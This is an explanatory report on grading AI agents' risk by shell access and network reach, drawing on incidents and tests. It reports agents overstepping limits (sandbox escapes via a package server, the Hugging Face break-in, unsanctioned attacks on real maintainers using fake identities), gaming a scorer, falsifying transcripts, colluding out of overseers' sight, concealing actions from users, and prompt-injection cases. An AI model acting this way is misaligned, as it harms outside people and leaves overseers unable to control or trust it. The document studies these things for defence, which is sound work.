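CrowdStrike says that in its own security tests, one filter checks shell commands and another checks tool calls made through MCP. The company acknowledges that neither filter backs up the other, that an unfamiliar command could get past the first, and that an unforeseen type of action would bypass both. It relies instead on limits that apply to every process, including a network that blocks outbound connections by default. CrowdStrike says that none of its offensive agents has escaped its intended sandbox. This is a security vendor's account of its own product, but its description of the filters' gaps is credible because admitting them is against the company's interest.

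### Three counterexamples

The first counterexample is an agent that has a shell but no network access and can still cause harm outside its sandbox. OpenAI gives the example of Prettier, a code formatter that many projects keep a copy of in a folder of installed packages. An agent in the Codex sandbox could add malicious code to that copy without any outbound connection. The change might not appear in Git's list of modified files, because projects often tell Git to ignore that folder. If the developer's editor runs Prettier whenever a file is saved, the next save could run the malicious code outside the sandbox.

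The code the agent left behind can run later with the developer's own access. If the editor has an internet connection, that code has both a shell and outbound access. A ban on writing outside the project would not prevent this, because the package is inside the project. Goel describes a related danger in build pipelines, where an agent in a restricted container can write scripts that later run with production credentials.

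The altered-package case weakens the claim that a shell without network access is contained, but a shell with network access is still more dangerous. Without a network, the attack needs another program to run the altered file, and the attacker has to prepare the malicious code without seeing how the developer's machine responds, at least until the code runs outside. An agent with a direct connection doesn't have to wait for a second program. Even in the altered-package case, the most serious harm comes from combining code execution with access to the outside.

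An email assistant is a harder case because it has no shell but can read an inbox and write to anyone. *Caging the Agents* recounts that Shapira and colleagues documented OpenClaw agents emailing sensitive information to arbitrary recipients, and that other people manipulated agents into sending libellous content to an entire mailing list. These agents also had shell access, so this is not a clean test of an agent without one, but the harm required only an email tool and something private to send.

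A leaked inbox can be worse than anything an agent could do with a shell and open internet access on an empty test machine. A doctor's messages may contain patient records, which nobody can make private again once they leak. Many services also send password reset links by email, and an attacker who receives one may be able to take over another account. The email assistant can therefore cause severe harm with network access and no shell.

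A payment agent can cause serious harm without a shell or open outbound access. Suppose a company gives an agent a single tool, which pays registered suppliers from the company's bank account and has no free-text field that could carry data out. The agent misreads an invoice for $9,000 and pays $90,000, which the company's permissions allow. If the supplier is insolvent or refuses to return the money, the loss may be permanent, even though no attacker was involved and no data leaked.

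As the email and payment cases show, "most dangerous" applies only when comparing versions of one agent with the same files, credentials and other tools. The set relation doesn't rank a payment agent against a coding agent on an empty machine, because neither can do everything the other can. The most harm an agent can do depends on what it can reach, and access to a bank account may matter more than the ability to run any number of programs.

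A shell with open outbound access is the most dangerous pair in the sense that it allows the widest range of harm. With both, the email assistant could still leak the inbox, but it could also search the machine, install software and log in to other systems. The payment agent would likewise gain these abilities on top of the ones it already has. The company can cap the payment agent's losses by limiting how much it may transfer. It has no comparable limit for an agent with a shell and open outbound access, because the worst outcome depends on all the logins left on the machine and all the systems that accept them.

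## What incidents and tests show about agents with both

An agent with both a shell and open outbound access can do more kinds of harm than an agent with either alone, but this doesn't show how such agents behave in practice. A clean test of the combination would run one model on the same tasks with a shell, with a network connection, with both, and with neither. The experiment that comes closest varied only the shell. Most of the other evidence comes from safety tests that went wrong, which didn't vary the agents' access.

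### The same model with and without a shell

*The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that look up hotel bookings. In each trial, the user was allowed to see records from three hotels but was working on only one. The agent had no database login, so it had to request bookings through a tool run by a separate server. A trial counted as a leak if the server returned a record from another hotel. The researchers checked this in the server's log rather than relying on the agent's account.

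The researchers tested several versions of the booking tool. In one, the agent named a hotel and the server checked only that the user was entitled to see it. In another, the tool had no field for a hotel, and the user's session determined which records came back. They also tried keeping the field and instructing the agent never to look at other hotels. Some requests contained planted instructions, while others asked for a comparison with a second hotel, as a real user might.

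The controlled comparison used a single model, Claude Opus 5. In 45 trials it had only the booking tools, and in another 45 it could also run shell commands and read, write and search files. The prompts and booking tools stayed the same. When the tool had no hotel field, the agent leaked in 0 of 15 trials without a shell and 0 of 15 with one. The researchers had expected the shell to make a difference, but they report that it didn't.

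A fairly common behaviour can easily go unseen in fifteen trials. If an agent leaks one time in ten, the chance of seeing no leak in 15 independent trials is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%. Baig and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 20% for each result. The test was also weaker than it appears from the totals, because only the request for a comparison ever led a model to get around the tool that lacked a hotel field, and Claude received that request with that tool only 13 times in the whole study.

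The results for the comparison request differ sharply between models:

| Model | Shell | Leaks when the agent could name a hotel | Leaks when it could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | In some trials | 18 of 18 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Yes | 3 of 3 | 1 of 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 3 of 3 | 11 of 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Yes | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B | No | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

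All twelve leaks in the last column came from agents that used their shell to widen their own access. They exploited a weakness in the test set-up that the live booking system doesn't have, and none of them told the user. An agent with only the booking tools could not have done this. Claude and the GPT-5.6 models also had shells and could have done the same, but didn't. Baig and colleagues conclude that an agent's capabilities limit what it can do, and the model's disposition determines what it does within that limit. A capability grade measures the limit, so the finding supports grading agents by access, but it gives no reason to expect every agent with a shell to misuse it.

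A shell matters little when an ordinary tool already permits the harm, as the column for agents that could name a hotel shows. The two small models at the bottom of the table had no shell, but they leaked both times because the booking tool gave them what they requested. The email assistant can likewise leak an inbox through an ordinary tool.

The researchers did not vary network access, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of outbound connections. They counted a leak whenever the agent obtained a record, whether or not it then sent the record to an outsider. The controlled part also covers only one model, and it added the shell and the file tools together, so it can't separate their effects.

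### Live internet access at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it told agents to break into a cyber range, a simulated network built for hacking exercises, and retrieve a hidden string of text. The agents ran in virtual machines isolated from AISI's other systems and had open internet access so they could download tools. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous hacking. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet.

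AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. The maintainer refused the change, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledges that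 in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their 44. All seven models had the same access, so access does not explain the differences between them. The figure for Mythos 5 is probably a poor guide to what it would do in separate deployments, because the runs were not independent. Most of the activity came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts and files it left behind.

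AISI stresses that no agent escaped its sandbox; the agents used network access that AISI had deliberately given them. Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given that the internet was open and the classifiers were off. This is a fair criticism of the set-up, but it doesn't explain why most runs went as intended. For the other runs, AISI points to the difficulty of the task and to prompts that, in a number of cases, misled the agent into believing it could not succeed within the rules. These factors are only part of the explanation, because some agents behaved the same way even when they had the information they needed.

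The incident is stronger evidence about the risk of network access than about the risk of a shell. All 19 actions took place on the live internet, so an agent without an outbound connection could not have taken any of them. An agent without a shell could still have created fake identities and messaged a maintainer if it had a browser that could fill in forms. The shell probably made it easier to write and test malicious code, but AISI did not run the same task without one. AISI already used finer network controls in its other evaluations, but those involved different tasks, so they can't serve as a comparison.

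### GPT-6 Astra in a simulation

In September 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. A supply-chain attack corrupts software that other people depend on, so shutting down the agent after a real attack would not remove the corrupted copies others had already installed.

OpenAI's documentation for Astra also describes independent simulations of this kind. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security vendor Socket, reports that Astra created fake identities, and that it sometimes requested permission, received no approval and continued anyway. Requests for approval are a safeguard only if the harness blocks the action until a person approves it.

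OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* claims that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Its evidence includes a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. This doesn't contradict AISI's result, because a model can misbehave less often in everyday coding but more often in another kind of test. OpenAI also acknowledges that models' awareness of being evaluated limits what these results can show.

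Unlike the hotel experiment, which compared levels of access, AISI's simulation compares models, so it doesn't show how much a shell or an outside connection changes Astra's behaviour.

### Evaluations that reached real organisations

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026, which prompted GitLab's warning about allowlisted services, began with agents that were not supposed to have open outbound access. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes containers in which agents could use a shell, Python, a browser and a package installer. Depending on the task, agents were supposed to have no internet access, or could browse within limits or download packages through an internal server. OpenAI ran the evaluation, a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym, without the classifiers it uses in its products.

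The boundary had already failed more than once. By 26 May, agents in a training run had reached the internet through the package server. In late June, agents in an earlier round of the same evaluation took administrator control of that server. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After the server went down on 4 July, OpenAI investigated and fixed the weaknesses it had found. It resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents began to get out again the next day.

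OpenAI's outbound controls initially blocked one of these agents, but it got past them through a previously unknown flaw in the package server. Between 10 and 13 July, agents found logins that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet and combined them with weaknesses in the company's systems. They ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve its datasets, took full control of at least one production machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one worker to administrator access across several clusters of machines.

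The incident combined several of the harms that require both a shell and outbound connections. The agents used stolen logins to move between systems, sent repeated commands to the machines they had taken over and copied private data out. Some of Hugging Face's controls limited the damage. For example, one GPT-5.6 Sol agent obtained temporary credentials for a production machine but could not use them to read the cluster's stored secrets. OpenAI found no evidence that the incident affected its own customers' data.

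The order of events allows a rough before-and-after comparison. The agents could run programs from the start, but they broke into Hugging Face's production systems only after they had a route to the internet. Other things changed over the same days, including how many agents were running and what they had learned from each other, so the break-in can't be attributed to outbound access alone. The incident also shows that command execution can put a network limit itself at risk, because the agents had the time and tools to probe the one service that connected them to the outside.

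OpenAI brought in outside researchers to study its agents' behavior. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given tasks that were impossible to complete as written. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass anyway.

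According to the report, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the evaluation. If that means at least 10,000, no more than about 7% joined the attack. That share doesn't measure the chance that a single agent with the same access would attack someone, because agents recruited one another and many probably never found the message board. The count of agents that joined is also limited by how it was made. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, worked from about 1,300 transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. They also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale.

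OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had trained that model to be highly persistent and never planned to release it. The company argues that the guardrails in its products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. That may be true, but the company responsible made that judgement after the incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell, was also involved, though it ran without its usual classifiers.

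Anthropic has also reported recent incidents. AISI considers these alongside OpenAI's incidents and the cyber range case, and concludes that harm may come from capable agents that exceed their authorised scope during internal research or when they have privileged access, as well as from people who misuse public models.

### A coding agent on a developer's laptop

An ordinary workstation is a useful contrast, because companies rarely ask their coding agents to break into anything. In July 2026 the security company Elastic investigated alerts from a developer's Mac running Claude Code. The agent had a shell and could contact outside sites, and some sessions ran with an option that skips permission prompts.

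On 23 July, programs started from the agent's shell logged in to a web application and retrieved figures such as spending. They also used a free tunnelling provider to give a service on the laptop a public internet address, and installed background jobs that would keep the connection alive after a restart. An attacker might do this to keep control of a stolen laptop, or a developer might do it to check a private dashboard from elsewhere.

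Elastic leaves both explanations open and does not confirm an intrusion. Its records show which programs ran and what they contacted, but not who asked for the work or whether the developer wanted it. The case is therefore good evidence that an ordinary coding agent can have and use a shell with outbound access, but only weak evidence that this access caused harm. It also supports Li et al.'s point that a harmful transfer can look like legitimate work. Elastic advises analysts to keep such alerts at high severity even when a trusted coding agent started the programs.

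Elastic also describes shorter cases on other machines. In one, the coding agent Cursor tried to extract stored logins from a Mac's keychain, and security software blocked the attempt. In another, Claude Code ran with its permission checks bypassed and downloaded a program that had no developer signature. Elastic selected these cases because they looked suspicious, so they can't show how often coding agents do such things.

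### Why these cases don't give a rate

We can't calculate from incident reports what share of ordinary agents with both abilities cause harm over a given period, because the reports begin with a harm or an alert, and nobody has counted the uneventful sessions on other machines. AISI's 122 runs do give a rate, but only for hacking tasks with the classifiers off.

Other AISI tests measured how often models break rules while carrying out offensive cyber tasks in simulated environments. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate and GPT-5.4 the highest, at 67 of 475 runs. Cheating included shortcuts and workarounds as well as explicitly prohibited actions. The figures suggest that rule-breaking is common under those conditions, but many of the violations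 would harm nobody outside the test.

The problem may persist even when the task has nothing to do with hacking. Irregular's *Emergent cyber behavior* tested agents that received no offensive or security-related instructions, only ordinary ones such as to be creative or to treat a task as urgent. When they met obstacles such as "access denied" errors, some disabled security defences on servers or secretly sent out company secrets. Coding agents regularly meet similar errors, so an ordinary task doesn't rule out this behaviour. The experiments were designed to study the behaviour, so they don't show how often it occurs in practice.

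Many incidents may also be missing from the reported cases. In the hotel experiment, the researchers' first detection program caught only 5 of the 12 agents that had widened their own access. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. AISI noticed its own incident through general security monitoring, three days after the behaviour began, and is now auditing past evaluations for cases it missed. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that two independent testing bodies made new disclosures on the same day in August. These disclosures could reflect more incidents, more careful searching, or both.

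If an agent takes a harmful action in 1% of runs, a researcher needs about 300 independent runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. Testing all four combinations of shell and network access would take about 1,200 runs for one model on one set of tasks. The tasks would need to resemble ordinary work, the usual safeguards would need to be on, and the simulated network would need to be convincing enough that the agent treated it as real.

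The result might also go out of date quickly. Baig and colleagues planted an instruction that posed as an official directive, in a setup where the booking tool let the agent name another hotel. GPT-5.4-mini complied in all 18 trials, while the three newer GPT-5.6 models complied in none of 15. A company that measured the first model and then upgraded to a newer one would have the wrong rate, even though the agent's tools and network access had not changed.

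## Assigning a low, medium or high grade

A reviewer can grade an agent without knowing how often it will misbehave. The inventory has already settled whether the agent has command execution, and whether its network reach is none, limited or open. These two findings pick out one cell of this table:

| | No reach | Limited reach | Open reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No command execution** | Low | Low | Medium |
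| **Command execution** | Medium | Medium | High |

As a function of command execution E and network reach R, the grade is:

- g(E, R) = high, if E = yes and R = open
- g(E, R) = low, if E = no and R = none or limited
- g(E, R) = medium, in every other case

This is a working rule that no standards body backs, and a company with different concerns could reasonably use a slightly different table. The rule also grades each agent separately, so agents that work together need a further step.

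Limited reach counts the same as none because outsiders can't collect what the agent sends to destinations on a sound allowlist. This is the roughest part of the rule, because an agent whose shell can install packages from a public index gets the same medium grade as one with an offline shell, even though only the first might bring in a malicious package. A reviewer who wants to tell them apart can write the reach next to the grade.

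### Why the table has this shape

More access can never lower a grade. If no < yes and none < limited < open, then:

E ≤ E′ and R ≤ R′ ⇒ g(E, R) ≤ g(E′, R′)

Adding a tool can't lower an agent's grade, because a new tool doesn't remove anything the agent could already do. Once a reviewer has found command execution and one open outbound route, nothing later in the inventory can bring the grade down. If the reviewer overlooks a tool, the grade may be too low but never too high.

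The same reasoning applies to tools added as safeguards. If a company gives an agent a tool that scans files for viruses, the agent may well become safer, but its grade stays the same because it can ignore the scanner. A block on outbound connections that the sandbox enforces can affect the grade, because it changes what the agent can reach.

The rule that more access can't lower a grade doesn't determine every grade. A web researcher and an offline agent with a shell both grade medium, but that doesn't mean they are equally dangerous, since each can cause harm that the other can't. A hospital might reasonably raise open reach without command execution to high, which would still follow the rule. But its email assistant would then have the same grade as an agent with a shell and open internet access, which can do far more.

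The table could also be read as simple addition, with one point for command execution and one for open reach. A points scheme goes wrong when it scores every tool or averages over many factors. Suppose a shell scores 3, a tool with open reach scores 3 and a read-only lookup scores 1. An agent with seven lookups then totals 7, while an agent with the shell and the open-reach tool totals only 6. If the scheme averages instead, the second agent scores 3, but adding eight lookups lowers its score to 1.4 even though it can still do everything it could before.

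*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) shows that an average score can reveal little about an agent's risk. It gives a typical tool-using agent a total of 25 and an average of 2.08, which implies twelve dimensions. The agent was placed in Tier 3, "High Risk", regardless of its average, because it scored 3 on both "System Reach" and "Data Egress Paths".

Grading an agent by its most dangerous tool avoids this dilution. Arthur's *Best Practices for Building Agents Recap*, a vendor's guide, recommends a similar method, classifying an agent by its highest-risk function. This method can still miss the risk of combining tools. The coding agent's test tool and fetch tool would each be graded medium alone, but together they raise the agent's grade to high. NHIMG, which publishes advice on managing machine identities, comes closer to the working rule by recommending tiering by "highest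 combined privilege".

A tool that nobody can explain counts as command execution with open reach, so the whole agent gets a high grade. This default is safer because someone who wants to lower the grade has to read the tool's code first, whereas nobody would have a reason to recheck a tool graded too low. The software for running agents in *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) is stricter and refuses calls to unknown tools.

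*Agent Skills* (2026) gives some evidence that assuming the worst doesn't push almost everything to the top grade, at least for tools that come with a description. It audited a marketplace of skills on four levels, under what it calls a worst-case interpretation, and put 54% at the lowest level and only 9% at the highest, which includes arbitrary command execution. A language model rated each skill from its name, description and instruction file, so it could have missed skills whose scripts do more than their instructions describe.

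### Published schemes with three levels

The closest published scheme for grading whole agents is in *What AI agents are and how to classify them*, a guide by the security vendor Mondoo. Its lowest level, "read-only", covers agents that can read but not modify anything. "Project-scoped" agents, such as a coding tool with no network access, can edit files and run commands within one project. "Full system" agents can access the entire filesystem and run arbitrary shell commands.

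*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), which studies how to interpret agents' use of tools, grades individual tools as low, medium or high. Read-only retrieval is low, writing within a contained scope is medium, and outbound communication and dangerous execution are high. The table below extends this scheme to whole agents by giving each agent the grade of its highest-graded tool.

| Command execution and reach | Working rule | Mondoo | *Beyond the Black Box* |
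|---|---|---|---|
| No execution, no reach | Low | Read-only, or project-scoped if it edits files | Low, or medium if it edits files |
| No execution, limited reach | Low | Read-only if it only retrieves | Low if it only retrieves, high if it sends messages |
| No execution, open reach | Medium | Read-only if it only fetches pages | Low if it only fetches pages, high if it sends email |
| Execution, no reach | Medium | Project-scoped within one project, full system beyond it | High for a shell |
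| Execution, limited reach | Medium | Unclear within one project, full system beyond it | High for a shell |
| Execution, open reach | High | Unclear within one project, full system beyond it | High for a shell |

The most important disagreement is in the third row. Mondoo puts the damage from a read-only agent's bad decision at zero, because no action can change state. This overlooks data theft, since an agent with a fetch tool can leak private files without changing anything. *Beyond the Black Box* also overlooks this risk when it grades search and retrieval as low.

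The two schemes also grade a shell higher than the working rule does. *Beyond the Black Box* rates a shell high even without a network connection, and an email tool high even without a shell. Both ratings are defensible for single tools. But if a company grades whole agents this way, it can't tell from a high grade whether an agent has one of these tools or both.

The paper calls its scheme heuristic, and the keyword lists give uneven results. The scheme grades a tool named "run-code" as medium and one named "python_exec" as high, though both names suggest running code. It grades 920 of the 968 listed tools as low. Those grades may be fair for the tools, but they are little help in grading agents, because a few powerful tools can determine what an agent can do even when it also has many harmless ones.

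### Five graded agents

Five examples show how the rule works, including one where it gives a poor answer.

| Agent | Command execution | Network reach | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document summariser that reads one folder | No | None | Low |
| Researcher that fetches any web page | No | Open | Medium |
| Coding agent with a shell and no network | Yes | None | Medium |
| Invoice-fixing agent with a sound allowlist | Yes | Limited | Medium |
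| Email assistant that can write to anyone | No | Open | Medium |

The summariser's low grade depends partly on how the company displays its summaries. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, notes that a request to load an image can carry stolen data. If the display loads images from any website, a hijacked summariser could write an image address that contains text from a document it has read. The display would then send that text to the website without the user clicking anything. With such a display, the agent would have open reach and a medium grade.

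The research agent, which searches the web and writes a briefing, gets a medium grade whether or not it has anything private to leak. If its fetch tool also lets the model write and run programs that filter pages, as one version of Anthropic's fetch tool does, the agent has command execution and gets a high grade.

The coding agent with a shell gets a medium grade only if no program with outbound access automatically runs the files the agent edits. If one does, as the developer's editor does in OpenAI's example of the altered code formatter, the reviewer should record open reach and a high grade.

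The invoice-fixing agent in the inventory grades high because it can run commands and fetch any public page. Suppose the company restricts the agent's fetch tool to two sites, the date library's documentation and github.com, where the library's users report bugs. The agent still grades high, because github.com fails the test for limited reach. If the company removes github.com, the agent's reach is limited, provided the company trusts whoever runs the documentation site, who can read the addresses the agent requests. The agent then grades medium. It can't grade low while it can edit and run tests.

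The email assistant can read its owner's inbox and send email to any address. It can't run programs, so it gets the same grade as the researcher. But the assistant can leak years of its owner's correspondence, while a researcher with no private files has very little to leak. The grades don't reflect this difference because the rule leaves out what an agent can read.

The grade also doesn't measure how much damage a single permitted action can do. The payment agent that overpaid a supplier gets a low grade, even though one misread invoice could cost the company $81,000.

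### The email assistant under the lethal trifecta

Several other schemes use inputs that the working rule leaves out. Willison's lethal trifecta, published in June 2025, uses three inputs: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. It does not grade agents on a scale. An agent with all three is vulnerable to data theft, and the remedy is to remove at least one.

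The email assistant has all three through its mailbox alone. The inbox is private, anyone can write to it, and the assistant can reply to anyone. Willison imagines someone emailing such an assistant instructions to forward its owner's password reset emails and then delete them. Deleting the emails makes the theft harder for the owner to notice.

Willison lists more than a dozen products in which people had demonstrated this kind of theft, among them ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. Vendors fixed almost all of these promptly, usually by closing the route through which the data left. This is good evidence for using network reach as an input to the grade, because the vendors stopped the leaks without having to make their models immune to planted instructions.

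The trifecta and the capability grade don't always match. The email assistant meets every condition of the trifecta but gets only a medium grade. A coding agent with a shell and no network also gets a medium grade and could wipe a disk, but it doesn't meet the trifecta because it can't communicate externally. Willison later acknowledged that the trifecta covers only data theft and that prompt injection can lead to "even nastier risks".

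### Meta's Rule of Two and its critics

Meta's Agents Rule of Two, from October 2025, widens the trifecta to include those other risks. It has three properties:

- [A] the agent can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] the agent can access sensitive systems or private data
- [C] the agent can change state or communicate externally

Meta says an agent should have at most two of these in a session, until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably. An agent that needs all three shouldn't run autonomously and needs supervision, through human approval or another reliable form of validation.

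The email assistant has all three properties, so under the Rule of Two it should not work unsupervised. Meta uses a nearly identical assistant as its main example and offers several ways to fix it. The assistant could process mail only from trusted senders, which removes [A]. It could run in a test environment with no sensitive data, which removes [B]. It could also write only to trusted recipients, or send a message only after a person has checked the draft, either of which removes [C].

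Most of these fixes leave the capability grade at medium. With trusted senders or a test mailbox, the assistant can still write to anyone, and human approval never changes a grade. Only the list of trusted recipients brings the grade down to low, because it limits who the assistant can write to. The company still has to check that none of their mailboxes automatically forwards mail to outsiders. The other fixes may reduce the risk just as much, but they depend on a trusted sender's account staying secure, on the test mailbox staying free of real data, or on a person reading each draft carefully.

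An agent can also switch from one pair of properties to another during a session. In Meta's example, it starts by browsing the internet with no access to internal systems. It then gains access to those systems but loses external communication for the rest of the session. The switch has to be one-way because hostile instructions from a page the agent read earlier may still be in its context window. If the agent could go back online, those instructions might make it send out what it had read in the internal systems.

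Meta's example turns off only communication. If the agent could still delete internal records afterwards, it would have all three properties, since [C] also includes changing state. The company would have to remove that ability too, or have someone approve the changes. For the capability grade, the reviewer should use the part of the session with the most access. An agent without command execution gets a medium grade because it starts with open network access.

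In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) praised the Rule of Two but disagreed with its diagram, which originally labelled every pair of properties "safe". He objected that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change state can do harm even without access to private data or systems. He also saw that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers any sensitive system, whether or not it is private. An agent without [B], such as one in a tight sandbox, can change things and communicate freely, but only with systems that don't matter to its user's security. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

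The reply answers much of the objection, but it depends heavily on which systems count as sensitive, and to whom. A definition centred on the user would not count harm to outsiders. Meta's example of an agent without [B] is a research assistant that fills out forms and sends requests to arbitrary web addresses. Its user's data may be safe, but a hijacked assistant could still harass or defraud the people who run those sites. The agents in AISI's cyber range test also targeted outsiders, although nobody had hijacked them.

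Meta also doesn't specify whether writing to the agent's own memory counts as changing state. This matters because the rule applies to one session at a time. If an agent stores notes from a hostile web page and loads them the next day, the new session has untrusted input from the start, even if the agent never goes online again.

Meta lists agent mistakes, hallucinations, excessive privileges, spam and help for attackers among the threats that its Rule of Two doesn't sufficiently address, along with milder effects of prompt injection, such as false information in an answer. It describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege and other common security principles. In one of Meta's examples, an internal coding agent with access to production systems satisfies the rule because a filter removes data from untrusted authors, but the filter wouldn't stop the agent from breaking production by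 mistake.

The case for removing properties rather than filtering inputs is still strong. Willison describes *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by researchers including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The paper tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. For most of these defences, the attack success rates originally reported were near zero. Attacks that adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Newer defences may do better, but these results are a good reason not to lower an agent's capability grade because it has a filter.

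### Tool tiers and permission modes

*SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a security system built into an agent's harness. It sorts tools into five tiers, in ascending order: read-only, write, execute, network and destructive. Before each call, the harness checks whether the tool's tier is within the agent's current ceiling.

Sending email fits best in the network tier, the fourth of five, and running shell commands in the execute tier, the third. The email assistant would therefore rank above a coding agent that has a shell but no network, although the working rule grades both medium. If the assistant could also delete mail, it would probably reach the top tier. These tiers rank tools one at a time, so adding a shell to the email assistant wouldn't raise its highest tier. They help in deciding which tool to switch off first, but they can't replace a grade for the whole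 agent.

SafeHarness uses other protections alongside the tiers. In one of its simulated cases, an agent had to share a customer list with a business partner, and a tool's output contained instructions to email the list to someone else. Without protection, the agent sent the email. SafeHarness removed the instructions, and a separate check gave the attempted email a risk score of 0.85. Any score of 0.7 or more blocks the call.

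The ceiling also changes during a session. When the system confirms an attack, it disables the agent's destructive tools. After further attacks, it disables the network tools and then the execute tools. After five consecutive safe actions, it restores one tier. An email assistant could therefore lose the ability to send mail and regain it a few steps later, so a reviewer should grade it with every tool switched on.

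Lin and colleagues tested the system on 200 tasks with simulated tools. With DeepSeek-V3.2 in its non-thinking mode and a simple harness, the attack success rate fell from 49.2% to 26.4%. This substantial drop reflects all the defences together, so it doesn't show how much the tiers contributed.

Agentao sets permissions mainly according to the mode that the user or host application chooses. Read-only mode allows inspection, "workspace-write" allows edits within a project, "full-access" allows most operations, and "plan" allows the agent to think and look around without side effects. The software then allows each tool call, refuses it or asks for confirmation.

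A mode can change an agent's capability grade if it removes a tool. Read-only mode would stop the email assistant from sending mail, so the assistant could grade low. Workspace-write mode would normally ask for confirmation before sending, and that request would leave the grade at medium. Full-access mode would probably let the assistant send mail.

A mode's name can also mislead a reviewer. Read-only mode refuses tools that aren't marked read-only, so a web-fetching tool with that mark could still give the agent open network access. In Jin and colleagues' published procedure, rules set by the host application override those of the workspace-write, full-access and plan modes, so a broad host rule could permit something the chosen mode would otherwise block. A reviewer should therefore grade the agent on the calls the software will accept.

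### Autonomy levels and risk labels

NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* sorts systems by how freely the model directs the work. A level 0 system makes one model call per request, and a level 1 system makes several calls in a fixed order. At level 2, the model chooses between paths at set points, and at level 3 it can decide freely which tools to use and when to stop.

An email assistant that decides for itself when to read, search and reply is at level 3. A version that always summarises each new message and then sends a standard reply is at level 1. Both versions have the same capability grade if they can send text from the inbox to any address.

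According to NVIDIA, a higher level makes a system harder to predict, and so harder to trace where untrusted data might end up, but doesn't by itself mean more risk. The risk comes mostly from the tools, and NVIDIA gives sending an email as an example of a sensitive action. For level 3 systems it suggests taint tracing, which marks a workflow once untrusted data has entered it, so that the software can block sensitive tools or require fresh approval. The email assistant could then no longer send freely after reading a stranger's message, which would be safe but would make it nearly useless if its job is to answer strangers.

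OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* describes a warning that OpenAI attaches to particular product features, mostly ones that involve network access. In Codex, for example, the network access setting has this label. OpenAI bases the label on its own judgement of whether the industry's safeguards fully address the risk, and the most common concern is prompt injection. A feature that lets an assistant email anyone could plausibly get the label, but OpenAI states no threshold for deciding. Even then, the label would not be a grade for the whole assistant.

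OpenAI may remove a label once safeguards improve, so a missing label is no evidence that an agent has limited reach. A capability grade would stay the same, because the agent could still send data to the same places. The label is better for warning users about a product today, but the grade better shows what would happen if the safeguards failed.

### When to add a check on data and irreversible actions

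Findings about private data and irreversible actions are simpler to record next to the grade than to include in it. Adding them to the working rule as two more yes-or-no inputs would expand the table from six cells to 24, and the owner could no longer tell from a high grade which access to remove.

An agent that has open reach and can read anything private needs a data check, whether its grade is medium or high. The check should cover both the data the owner meant to provide and any other data the agent can find, such as logins that a shell can read. An agent with limited reach doesn't need this check as long as its allowlist stays sound.

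The second check is necessary at any grade, even low, when an agent can do something its owner can't undo, such as sending a message, paying a bill, deleting the only copy of a file or publishing a package. Agents with command execution nearly always need it. The exception is an agent that can't act on outside systems and whose files all have backups it can't change.

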